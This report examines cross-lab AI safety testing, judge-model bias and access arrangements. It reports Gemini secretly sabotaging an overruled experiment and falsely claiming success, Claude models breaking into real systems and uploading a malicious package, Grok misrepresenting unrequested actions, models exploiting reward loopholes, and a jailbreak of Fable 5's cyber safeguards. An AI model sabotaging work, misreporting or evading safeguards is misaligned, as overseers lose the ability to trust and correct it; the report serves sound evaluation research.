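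Anthropic tested rivals' models again in 2026. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports new scenarios run on models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. In one scenario, the model was a research agent at an AI company whose managers had overruled its ethical objections to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In the run that the paper describes most fully, it replaced a key file with zeros, reported that everything had worked, and admitted the sabotage only when a colleague asked precise questions. Ten other models never sabotaged the work secretly, although many openly interfered with it.

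Twenty runs are enough to establish that Gemini's behaviour wasn't a fluke, but too few to clear the other models. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that *n* runs will catch it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a fault occurs in 5% of runs, a tester has only a 64% chance of seeing it in twenty runs, but a 99% chance in a hundred. If it occurs once in a thousand runs, the tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Testing on that scale can look like distillation, so a careful test for rare faults is more likely than a superficial one to get the tester's account suspended.

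Lynch and colleagues also warn that they refined this scenario by repeatedly testing it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A different version might have exposed bad behavior in another company's model instead. Gemini's output mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model's, which makes it harder to know how Gemini would behave in real use.

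Google could also reply that it never promised otherwise, because it hasn't published a specification of how Gemini should behave comparable to Anthropic's and OpenAI's for their models. Without one, outsiders can discover bad behaviour but have fewer claims to check. A specification can also be faulty. Participants in an Anthropic programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab generated over 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles. Anthropic reports that the answers from its own, OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models helped expose contradictions in a published specification.

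### Amazon's finding and the export order

Researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, tested Fable 5 soon after its release in June 2026 and found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. With suitable prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities that it should have declined to look for, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

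According to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, the finding reached the US government, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's researchers had raised it with officials. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

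Anthropic said the finding was much less serious than the order implied. It tried the same tasks on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. The safeguard had failed, but other models could provide what it let through. Anthropic could make this argument only because it could run its rivals' models.

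One outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report" (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic had given her the report, and it presumably chose people it thought would be fair or sympathetic.

Anthropic also changed its account. At first it maintained that its safeguards had prevented the researchers from generating working exploit code, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. By 30 June it acknowledged the one demonstration. A demonstration isn't necessarily a working attack, so the two statements may be compatible, but the earlier one was more reassuring. Outside checks are useful for claims like this.

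Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after an absence of nearly three weeks. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 harder to use for defending computer systems. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how dangerous the original weakness was, and the companies and officials involved had no agreed way to judge that.

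### Whether safety depends on rival testers

One argument for letting rivals test each other's models is that labs miss serious faults in their own. Anthropic has provided good evidence of this. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic wrote that "our pre-release auditing did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It had first treated the incidents largely as operational failures, because Claude kept saying in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that Claude had explained away strong evidence that it was not. Anthropic also overlooked the fourth incident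 until it was gathering transcripts to share with METR.

A rival probably wouldn't have caught this fault either. The models ran for 10 to 34 hours at a time without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic believes Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. A rival using the public API would have seen little beyond those blocks. It would have had a better chance with reduced safeguards if it thought of a test that Anthropic hadn't, such as a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs about whether the setting was real.

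Rivals have found other faults, the most striking of which is Gemini's secret sabotage. Amazon also found a real gap in Fable 5's safeguards within days of the model's release. Neither case proves that only a rival could have found the fault. Rivals' clearest advantage is that they already have staff, computing power and large collections of tests built for their own models. In 2025, OpenAI ran its tests on Claude with minimal changes and found the process straightforward.

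Despite the restrictions, a lab that keeps its account can still do a lot of useful testing, short of jailbreaks, unless the supplier secretly weakens some of the answers. A lab that loses its account can do almost no testing on a hosted model. The restrictions also affect labs unequally. Anthropic can test DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, whose weights are public, but its rules bar both companies from testing Claude.

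Independent evaluators can do some of this work better than rivals. Anthropic has agreed to let METR see transcripts and interview employees, who may share confidential information. It would be very unlikely to give OpenAI the same access. METR also reviewed the argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) that Anthropic's models posed a very low risk of acting on their own in ways that lead to catastrophe. Claims of that kind depend on how a lab uses its models internally, which a rival can't see through an API account. But *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about the field's independence and scientific quality, even as OpenAI and Anthropic expand their use of independent evaluation. An evaluator that depends on a lab for access might hesitate to offend it, while a large rival has less to fear.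 Testing by both is therefore more useful than testing by either alone, though the evidence doesn't show how many faults only a rival would catch.

### Reasons to distrust a rival's tests

A lab gains customers if people believe a rival's model is dangerous. It can exaggerate the danger without lying, by searching until it finds a scenario in which the rival's model does badly and its own does well. Readers of a headline about blackmail or sabotage will rarely look up how the testers chose the scenario. The Fable 5 episode suggests how much such a headline could harm a developer, although there is no evidence that Amazon exaggerated anything, and as a shareholder it stood to lose if Anthropic did badly.

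The published tests contain less of this bias than one might fear. OpenAI disclosed that its grader had been unfair to Claude instead of letting the lower scores stand. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own best model, and its blackmail study found that Claude Opus 4 did as badly as the worst of its competitors. Labs have another reason to dramatise results, however. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something "visceral enough to land with people" to describe to policymakers. That motive favours alarming scenarios over typical ones, without favouring any one lab.

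Two labs that test each other may also be too gentle. Each knows that the other is about to publish results on its models, and both benefit if the public concludes that the industry is checking itself. In the 2025 exchange, the labs published at the same time, which at least kept either from adjusting its report in response to the other's. Results that would embarrass a lab are also some evidence against leniency, and the exchange produced some, such as the GPT models' willingness to help plan terrorist attacks.

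Testing a rival's model can reveal each company's methods to the other. When OpenAI runs a private test through Claude's API, the questions pass through Anthropic's computers. Anthropic could train Claude to do well on them, which would make the test useless. OpenAI, meanwhile, sees thousands of Claude's answers, perhaps with its reasoning, which is also what someone trying to distill Claude would want. The failed 2026 deal included a promise not to keep data, which would have reduced both risks, but neither company could easily have verified that the other was complying. A lab can protect its best tests by using them only on its own models, but then it won't learn whether a rival's model would pass them.

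## Using a rival's model as a testing instrument

A lab can also use a rival's model to test its own. Frontier labs already have capable models, so a rival's model is worth using only if the lab's own models are poor at testing related models. Research since 2024 suggests that they often are, because models tend to favour text like their own and related models tend to make the same mistakes. But models from different companies also share many mistakes, so a rival's model is only partly independent as a tester.

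### How one model tests another

A model judge grades the outputs of another model. A researcher writes a rubric that describes a behaviour, such as deceiving the user, and sets a scale for scoring it. Software sends the rubric and a transcript to the judge, which returns a score and usually its reasons. The researcher averages the scores and reads the transcripts with the worst scores. A judge can instead compare two answers and pick the better one.

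A model can also write the tests. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates many scenarios that might bring out a given behaviour, then measures how often and how badly a model misbehaves in them. The researchers tested 16 models for four behaviours. The tool's scores correlated strongly with the researchers' own labels and reliably separated ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones.

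An auditor model questions another model over many turns and adapts to its answers. In Anthropic's tool Petri, the researcher gives the auditor a seed instruction that briefly describes what to investigate. The auditor makes a plan, writes the target model's standing instructions, plays the user, and invents both the target's tools and the results they return. If the target resists, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try something else. By default, a conversation lasts up to 30 turns. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions and cites the messages behind each score, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation.

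Researchers choose the auditor, target and judge separately, so a lab can use a rival's model in one role and its own in another. A rival's model is most likely to cause problems as the auditor, because the auditor has to write the harmful requests. Meridian Labs warns that model providers may block accounts that generate too many of them.

Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing AI models, in October 2025 after a trial with 111 seed instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute uses it extensively to test whether models would sabotage AI research. With the third version, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral. The handover doesn't make the judge model neutral, because whoever runs Petri still has to choose that model, often from a company whose models are among those being graded.

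### Favouring their own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) is an early test of self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own outputs. The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time. The researchers therefore asked every question in both orders and averaged the results.

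The models still favoured their own summaries. In each pair, the two models' preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, which couldn't happen if both judged quality accurately. The models could also recognise their own writing to some extent, and GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better, their self-preference rose roughly in line with their self-recognition. That suggests a causal link, though Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove one.

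A model might prefer its own answers because they are better or because it is biased towards them. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated these explanations by using tasks with checkable answers. Much of the self-preference of capable models was justified. But judges also favoured their own wrong answers, particularly on tasks they were bad at, and stronger models did this more when they were wrong. Having the judge reason at length before grading reduced this bias.

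Hiding which model wrote an answer seems to do very little to reduce self-preference, a judge model's tendency to favour its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared the rank a judge gave each answer with the rank given by a panel of outside judges. When the researchers revealed which model had written each answer, self-preference fell by only about 8%. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own answers, although the family figure included the judge's own answers. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), other researchers have found family favouritism even after adjusting for the quality of the answers. In other settings, however, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that author labels can push scores in either direction.

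These results make one of Anthropic's checks less reassuring. Anthropic asks its models to grade transcripts of bad behaviour, telling them in one version that Claude wrote the transcript and in another that a different frontier model did. Claude Mythos 5.1 was just 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient towards transcripts labelled as Claude's, but the test measures only the effect of the label. If judges mostly respond to the text, as in the medical study, the test would miss most of their self-preference.

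Anthropic relies heavily on Claude models to judge other Claude models. In its main behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1, the auditors were Claude Mythos 5 and a version of it without the usual safeguards, and Mythos 5 was also the judge. The audit covered about 2,100 scenarios in about 4,100 sessions. Anthropic's list of seven potential blind spots in the audit doesn't include the close relationship between judge and target.

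Anthropic uses the audit's scores mainly to compare Claude models with each other, so equal leniency towards all of them would largely cancel out. The audit also rated Mythos 5 as worse behaved than both Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, so the judge doesn't seem to have favoured itself. But neither point rules out a fault that every Claude model has and no Claude judge detects.

### Making the same mistakes

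Even an impartial judge will miss an error that it would make itself. If a model recommends a dangerous drug dose and the judge makes the same mistake about the dose, it will approve the answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much a model's similarity to its judge affects its grades. They put 8,707 difficult questions to 39 models, once with multiple-choice options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and how similar its mistakes were to each judge's. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

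The judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. But after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen's 41%.

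*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third if the models had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. When some of the models were used as judges, they overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company.

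Whether two models came from the same company had surprisingly little effect on how often they made the same mistakes. After adjusting for other factors, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about two percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and seven points more often on the second. On the first, accuracy mattered more than the developer, and more accurate models made more similar mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although no public information connects the two.

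Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in 130 models. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and the more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes became. If that trend has continued, the best rival judge may also be one of the less independent ones. However, both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. Neither measured how often today's frontier models miss the same harmful answers, which a safety team would need to know.

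Newer evidence suggests that judge models also share biases that people don't. Adding judges from more companies wouldn't remove a bias that they all share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of how wordy an answer was had a correlation of 0.87 with its actual length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. The judges' ratings of a model's behaviour also tended to agree with the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not.

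### What a second judge adds

Suppose a lab's judge misses 20% of harmful answers, and the lab adds a second judge that also misses 20%. If the lab investigates every answer that either judge flags, a harmful answer escapes only when both miss it. With independent errors, that happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it happens 12% of the time. For a miss rate *p* and a correlation ρ, the share that both judges miss is

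*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the share that both would miss by coincidence. The second is the extra share they miss because they have the same weaknesses. In the example, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08.

| Correlation between the judges' errors | Missed by both, per 1,000 harmful answers | Missed by only one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 320 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 240 |
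| 0.5 | 120 | 160 |
| 0.75 | 160 | 80 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 |

If two of the lab's own judges had a correlation of 0.75, and replacing one with a rival's judge lowered it to 0.5, the lab would catch 40 more harmful answers in every thousand. If the correlation stayed at 0.75, the lab would gain nothing from the replacement. A judge with a lower miss rate would also help, whether it came from the rival or the lab, but the specific advantage of a rival's judge is that it may lower the correlation.

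Reviewing every answer that either judge flags also increases false alarms. If each judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, the two together flag almost 10% when their errors are independent and about 7% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. People therefore have more harmless answers to read when the judges are more independent.

Disagreements between judges are useful even when nobody knows the right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that two experts who disagree can't both be entirely right. A lab can have people read the transcripts on which its judges disagree. But closely related judges rarely disagree, and a lab could mistake their agreement for accuracy.

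A lab can estimate ρ by having people identify a few hundred harmful answers and checking which ones each judge catches. If the judges agree on a share *a* of the answers, and would agree on a share *e* by chance, their similarity is

(*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

This measure equals ρ when both judges miss the same share of answers. Goel and colleagues use a version that also accounts for how confident the models are. In the example, two independent judges would both catch 64% of harmful answers and both miss 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If the actual judges agree on 84%, their agreement is 16 percentage points higher, out of a possible 32, so ρ is 0.5.

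### Changing the judge in Petri

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports tests in which two auditor models each ran 181 seed instructions on every target model. Three judge models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each scored the resulting 362 transcripts per target, for a total of 1,086 scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best and were about equal. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users.

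The published results are averages over the three judges, so they don't show how much the ranking depends on any one judge. Claude Opus 4.5 was both a judge and a target. If it had rated its own transcripts 0.06 too favourably on the 0-to-1 scale, its average would have improved by 0.02. If it had been the only judge, its score would have improved by the full 0.06. Using a panel reduces the effect of one judge's self-preference, but even a small remaining bias could decide a near tie.

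xAI had no model on the panel to favour Grok. But favouritism among the judges is unlikely to explain Grok's result, because Anthropic examined the transcripts and found that Grok repeatedly took actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them.

Averaging three judges with correlated errors also reduces random error less than averaging three independent ones. If the judges' errors are equally large and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging *n* judges reduces random error as much as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. With three judges and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.5 independent judges.

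Because the judge sees only the finished transcript, a lab can grade the same conversations again with another judge and attribute any change in the scores to the judge. Changing the auditor makes scores harder to compare, since a new auditor holds different conversations. A lab could do most of its testing with its own model as judge and send a sample of transcripts to a rival's model, which would cost little and show how much the two judges' scores differ.

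Changing the judge cannot fix an unrealistic test, however, and models that recognise a test may behave better than usual. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. In audits for cheating on coding tasks, their measure of how well a transcript passes for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. A lab that did this with a rival's hosted model as the auditor would send the rival its code. This is a good reason to use an in-house auditor for the most realistic tests, even if a rival's model judges some of the others.

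### What a competing-use clause covers

A competing-use clause probably allows a lab to use a rival's model as a judge, an auditor or a writer of test scenarios, as long as the lab uses the results only for testing. If the lab later trains its model on those scenarios or the auditor's conversations, it is using the rival's outputs to build a competitor.

The clause applies most clearly when a lab uses the judge's grades to train its own model. In a typical setup, the lab's model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge grades them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make highly graded answers more likely. After many repetitions, the model has learned many of the judge's preferences. The four suppliers' bans on this use apply even if the judge grades only honesty or harmlessness and the lab's sole aim is to make its model safer.

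Using a rival's model to monitor a training run is less clear-cut. Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read samples from its training runs and look for cheating. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also found that some computer-use tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords, and it removed them from later runs. If OpenAI used Claude to find such tasks in its own training, Claude's grades would not enter the reward, but acting on them would change what OpenAI's next model learned. Anthropic could reasonably call that building a competing model, though it is also one of the most valuable safety checks a lab can make.

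Suppliers have good reason to protect the grades their models give. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more when the pair made different mistakes, although much of this relationship disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the gap in accuracy between the two models. So a rival's model, which is a useful judge because its mistakes differ from those of the model it grades, probably also produces useful training labels for the same reason.

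The ban on using grades in training hinders safety teams less than it might seem to. Once a lab trains a model against a judge, that judge becomes a poor test of the model, because training also rewards any faults the judge misses. A careful lab would therefore keep at least one judge out of training anyway, and a rival's judge is a natural choice. The ban does the most harm during training, when the lab has to rely on judges that may share its model's blind spots. Even a judge kept out of training can shape the model, though more slowly, if the lab keeps retraining until the model scores well with that judge.

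### Substitutes

Open-weight models are the most obvious substitute because transcripts stay inside the lab and no supplier can withdraw access. However, they may be weaker than the best closed models.

A less accurate model can be the better second judge if its errors are more independent of the first judge's. Suppose a lab's main judge misses 20% of harmful answers and an open-weight judge misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.2 between their errors. The share of harmful answers that both miss is *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)), where *p* and *q* are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation, which gives about 9.7%. If the second judge were instead an in-house model that missed only 20%, but whose errors had a correlation of 0.75 with the main judge's, the share that both miss would be 16%.

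Some open-weight models are less independent of one lab than of others. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot distilled Claude, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi models may have picked up some of Claude's mistakes along with its abilities. They would then be less useful to Anthropic as second judges than to OpenAI or Google.

Open weights also make results easier to repeat. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* describes a project that used a particular version of GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud as its judge. That version is no longer accessible there, so nobody can repeat the measurements exactly through that service. A safety team that compares models over several years would benefit from keeping one open-weight judge throughout, even if it also uses newer ones.

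Older models are cheap, but they go out of date quickly as judges. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was one of three models that scored Claude Mythos Preview in Petri, according to the summary page *Petri*. In July, Apollo Research (2026) listed Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small models as rarely useful as single judges because other models beat them on every measure. An outclassed model might still be useful alongside a better one if it makes different errors, but a lab's own older models are related to the model it is testing.

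Anthropic used older models to check its computer-use tasks for loopholes before training, but they missed some that Mythos 5.1 later exploited. Anthropic has since found that weaker models catch more of these loopholes when given much more computing time and better instructions. A lab without access to a rival's best model could partly compensate in the same way.

A lab can also train its own judge. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that small models trained specifically for grading can outperform larger general models and resist common biases better. But as the title suggests, such a judge may not stay reliable when newer models write the answers. It may also inherit its base model's knowledge gaps. Changing the architecture may not avoid this, since Goel and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that models with an alternative architecture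 might not increase diversity much.

Human reviewers make different mistakes from models, as the ratings of wordiness suggest, but they are slow. At 15 minutes each, reading all 4,100 sessions in Anthropic's audit once would take one person over 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. It would probably take longer, because many sessions contain several conversations. Reviewers can also miss sabotage hidden in a long coding session, and a frontier model from another company is probably hardest to replace for finding it.

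Human graders are more useful for checking the judges. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing each judge with correct answers separately for every model it grades, because a judge's error depends on which model it is grading. A lab could use the same human-labelled sample to compare a rival's judge with an open-weight one. If both lower the correlation and miss harmful answers to about the same extent, the lab would lose little if it were cut off from the rival's judge.

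## Ways to keep safety access open between rivals

A lab that wants to test a rival's model, or use it to test its own, usually depends on the rival's goodwill. Labs, researchers and governments have proposed five ways to make access more reliable, and have tried most of them at least in part.

| Arrangement | Who gets access, and to what | Who can withdraw it | What limits competitive misuse | What labs have tried |
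|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception in the terms of service | Any customer, to the ordinary API | The supplier, within limits it has accepted | A ban on training with the results | Anthropic's promise to OpenAI, outside its standard terms |
| Reciprocal agreement | The labs that sign, to whatever they negotiate | Either lab | Each lab's fear of losing its own access | The 2025 exchange, and a deal that failed in 2026 |
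| Safe harbour | Anyone who tests in good faith, to the public product | The supplier, but not because of the testing | Rules on conduct and disclosure | Programmes for reporting some kinds of flaw |
| Vetted access | Organisations the supplier chooses, to a less restricted model | The supplier or a government | Selection, and limits on purpose | Project Glasswing |
| Independent evaluation | A third party, sometimes to internal models and records | The lab, unless the law requires the evaluation | Confidentiality rules and redaction | Work by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes |

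### An exception in the terms of service

The easiest change would be a clause that lets competitors test a supplier's models for safety. Anthropic made OpenAI a similar promise in 2025, but only in a public statement, and it kept the power to decide which tests qualified. Suppliers can write narrow exceptions, as OpenAI did for classifiers. The following clause is illustrative and doesn't come from any supplier's contract.

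An AI supplier's terms could include an exception that lets customers use its services to test the safety of any AI model, including one that competes with those services, and publish the results. Customers could not train a model on outputs from these tests or use the outputs to reproduce a capability of the services. They would have to run the tests from a separate, registered account and record who reads the outputs. The supplier could suspend this account only for a breach committed through it, to comply with the law, or to prevent serious harm. An independent reviewer, who could inspect the customer's record, would settle any dispute within 14 days. Customers would have to tell the supplier about a working attack on its safeguards 30 days before publishing it.

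The supplier can see the rival's requests but not what the rival does with the answers. The record of who reads the answers provides that information. A neutral reviewer, not the supplier, inspects the record because a competitor could learn from it who was working on what.

Some safety tests also reveal how a capability works. Suppose Google tests whether Claude hides sabotage during a coding task that lasts several days. The testers have to read thousands of steps of Claude's work, which also show how Claude divides up a long job, checks its results and recovers from mistakes. Google would like Gemini to do all of that well. The clause allows the test but forbids Google from training Gemini on the transcripts. If the test reveals a fault that Gemini shares, Google can still fix it with its own training examples.

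Ideas are harder to contain than transcripts. A tester might mention to a colleague that Claude keeps a list of unfinished checks, and the Gemini team might build the same thing. That would probably break the second paragraph of the clause, but Anthropic would struggle to prove where the idea came from, especially if Google's published report had mentioned it. The clause could require a cool-off period that keeps testers off related product work for a few months. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cool-off periods among its protocols for outside assessors. But safety researchers at a lab often help to train its models, so a cool-off period would keep them from much of their normal work. It seems better to protect the transcripts, which a distiller would need in bulk, and accept that some ideas will leak.

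The clause works less well for a safety team that shares an account with a product team instead of registering its own. The supplier can still close the shared account over what the product engineers do with it. This is hard on safety researchers who did nothing wrong, but the supplier can't tell the two teams' requests apart, and registering a separate account is easy.

If the safety team has its own account, the supplier can close the product account and leave the safety account open. The product engineers then have a reason to send their requests through the safety account. The supplier might notice a lot of ordinary programming there, but it would be hard to tell whose it was, because safety researchers write software too. The account's terms could bar coding agents. The researchers would then have to write their test software with another tool, which might slow them down, but they would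 keep the access they can't replace. A cap on the number of requests would also reassure the supplier, provided it allows the thousands of runs needed to test for rare faults.

### Reciprocal agreements

A supplier has little reason to offer such a clause unless it wants the same from its rivals, and a reciprocal agreement makes that trade explicit. The agreement can also cover access that ordinary customers never get, such as to a model with some filters removed. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic argued after the 2025 exchange that such tests improve when labs compare notes, because one team can't think of every useful scenario.

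When two labs give each other access for safety testing, each has to keep to the terms because the other can retaliate by withdrawing access. This works between labs that need each other's access about equally. A small developer has nothing to offer in return if no other lab is eager to test its model, and a dispute between two large labs could end access for both at once.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, would be an obvious place for a wider agreement. Amazon and Meta joined it in 2024. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing this information is useful, but a lab warned about a rival's model still can't run the model to check the warning.

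Competition law need not prevent rivals from testing each other's models. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include exchanges of information between competitors. But in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to break the law, because such information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. Results of safety tests on released models are similar in this respect. A research venture can get further protection by notifying the government under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Anyone who sues it successfully can then recover only actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount.

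Labs take more risk if they discuss prices, release dates, computing capacity or the abilities of unreleased models. A lab that learns its rival's next model is late can compete less hard, which hurts customers. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that competitors can break EU competition law by exchanging information at a single meeting. The agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic nearly signed in 2026 covered only commercial models, so it would have avoided much of this risk.

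Labs also take a legal risk if they use a testing agreement to decide together whom to refuse access. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), American courts can condemn a group's exclusion of a competitor without a full inquiry if the group controls something that competitors need. An agreement among the largest labs should therefore have published conditions for joining.

### Safe harbours

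A safe harbour protects testers who have no agreement with the supplier. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who test the companies' models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, and not to close those researchers' accounts for doing so. The second promise is more important for hosted models, since a researcher can lose an account long before anyone files a lawsuit. To stop abusers from claiming this protection, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies could give suspended users a fair appeal.

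*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard forms for reporting flaws, and programmes that accept reports of all kinds of flaw, not only security bugs. It also proposes a centre that would pass each report to every company whose model might share the flaw. The centre would help rivals directly, because an attack that works on Claude often works on GPT too.

Labs have adopted parts of this. Around the time of the first paper, OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety. In 2026 Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws, for reporting ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The programme doesn't cover tests of whether Fable deceives people. An invitation to report jailbreaks also doesn't necessarily guarantee that researchers who find them will keep their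 accounts.

American law doesn't guarantee researchers access to AI models. In 2024 researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the ban on breaking digital locks, so that they could test AI models for bias and other harms. The Office refused, largely because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over accounts rather than from the ban.

It is also unclear whether a rival can test in good faith, since it gains from whatever it finds. Software security offers an encouraging precedent. Google's Project Zero has looked for flaws in other companies' products, including Microsoft's and Apple's, since 2014, and normally publishes them after 90 days. Microsoft complained in 2015 that Google had published one flaw two days before the fix was due, but the practice continued. A fixed deadline for every company protects the public without anyone having to judge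 the tester's motives. However, Project Zero can usually run the software on its own computers, while a team testing a hosted model can lose access halfway through.

### Vetted access and the severity scale

With vetted access, the supplier gives selected organisations more access than it gives the public. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, which let chosen organisations use its Mythos models to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic later added about 150 more organisations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

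Amazon, Microsoft and Google are Glasswing partners, although they develop models that compete with Claude. They also invest in Anthropic and resell its models. OpenAI, Meta and xAI weren't among the launch partners Anthropic named. Choosing partners is a good protection against misuse, but it favours rivals the supplier already trusts or depends on. The access is also meant for defending computer systems, so a partner that wanted to test Mythos for deception would presumably need separate permission.

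Governments can also withdraw this kind of access. The June 2026 export order forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5. On 26 June the US government approved its return for a set of American organisations, but four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones. A foreign lab that relied on vetted access for a long series of tests would have had to stop testing.

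The order followed Amazon's discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then began drafting a common scale for how serious such jailbreaks are, with help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates a jailbreak from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines scores on four questions:

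1. How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
2. How many kinds of attack does it work for?
3. How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
4. How easily could an attacker find out about it?

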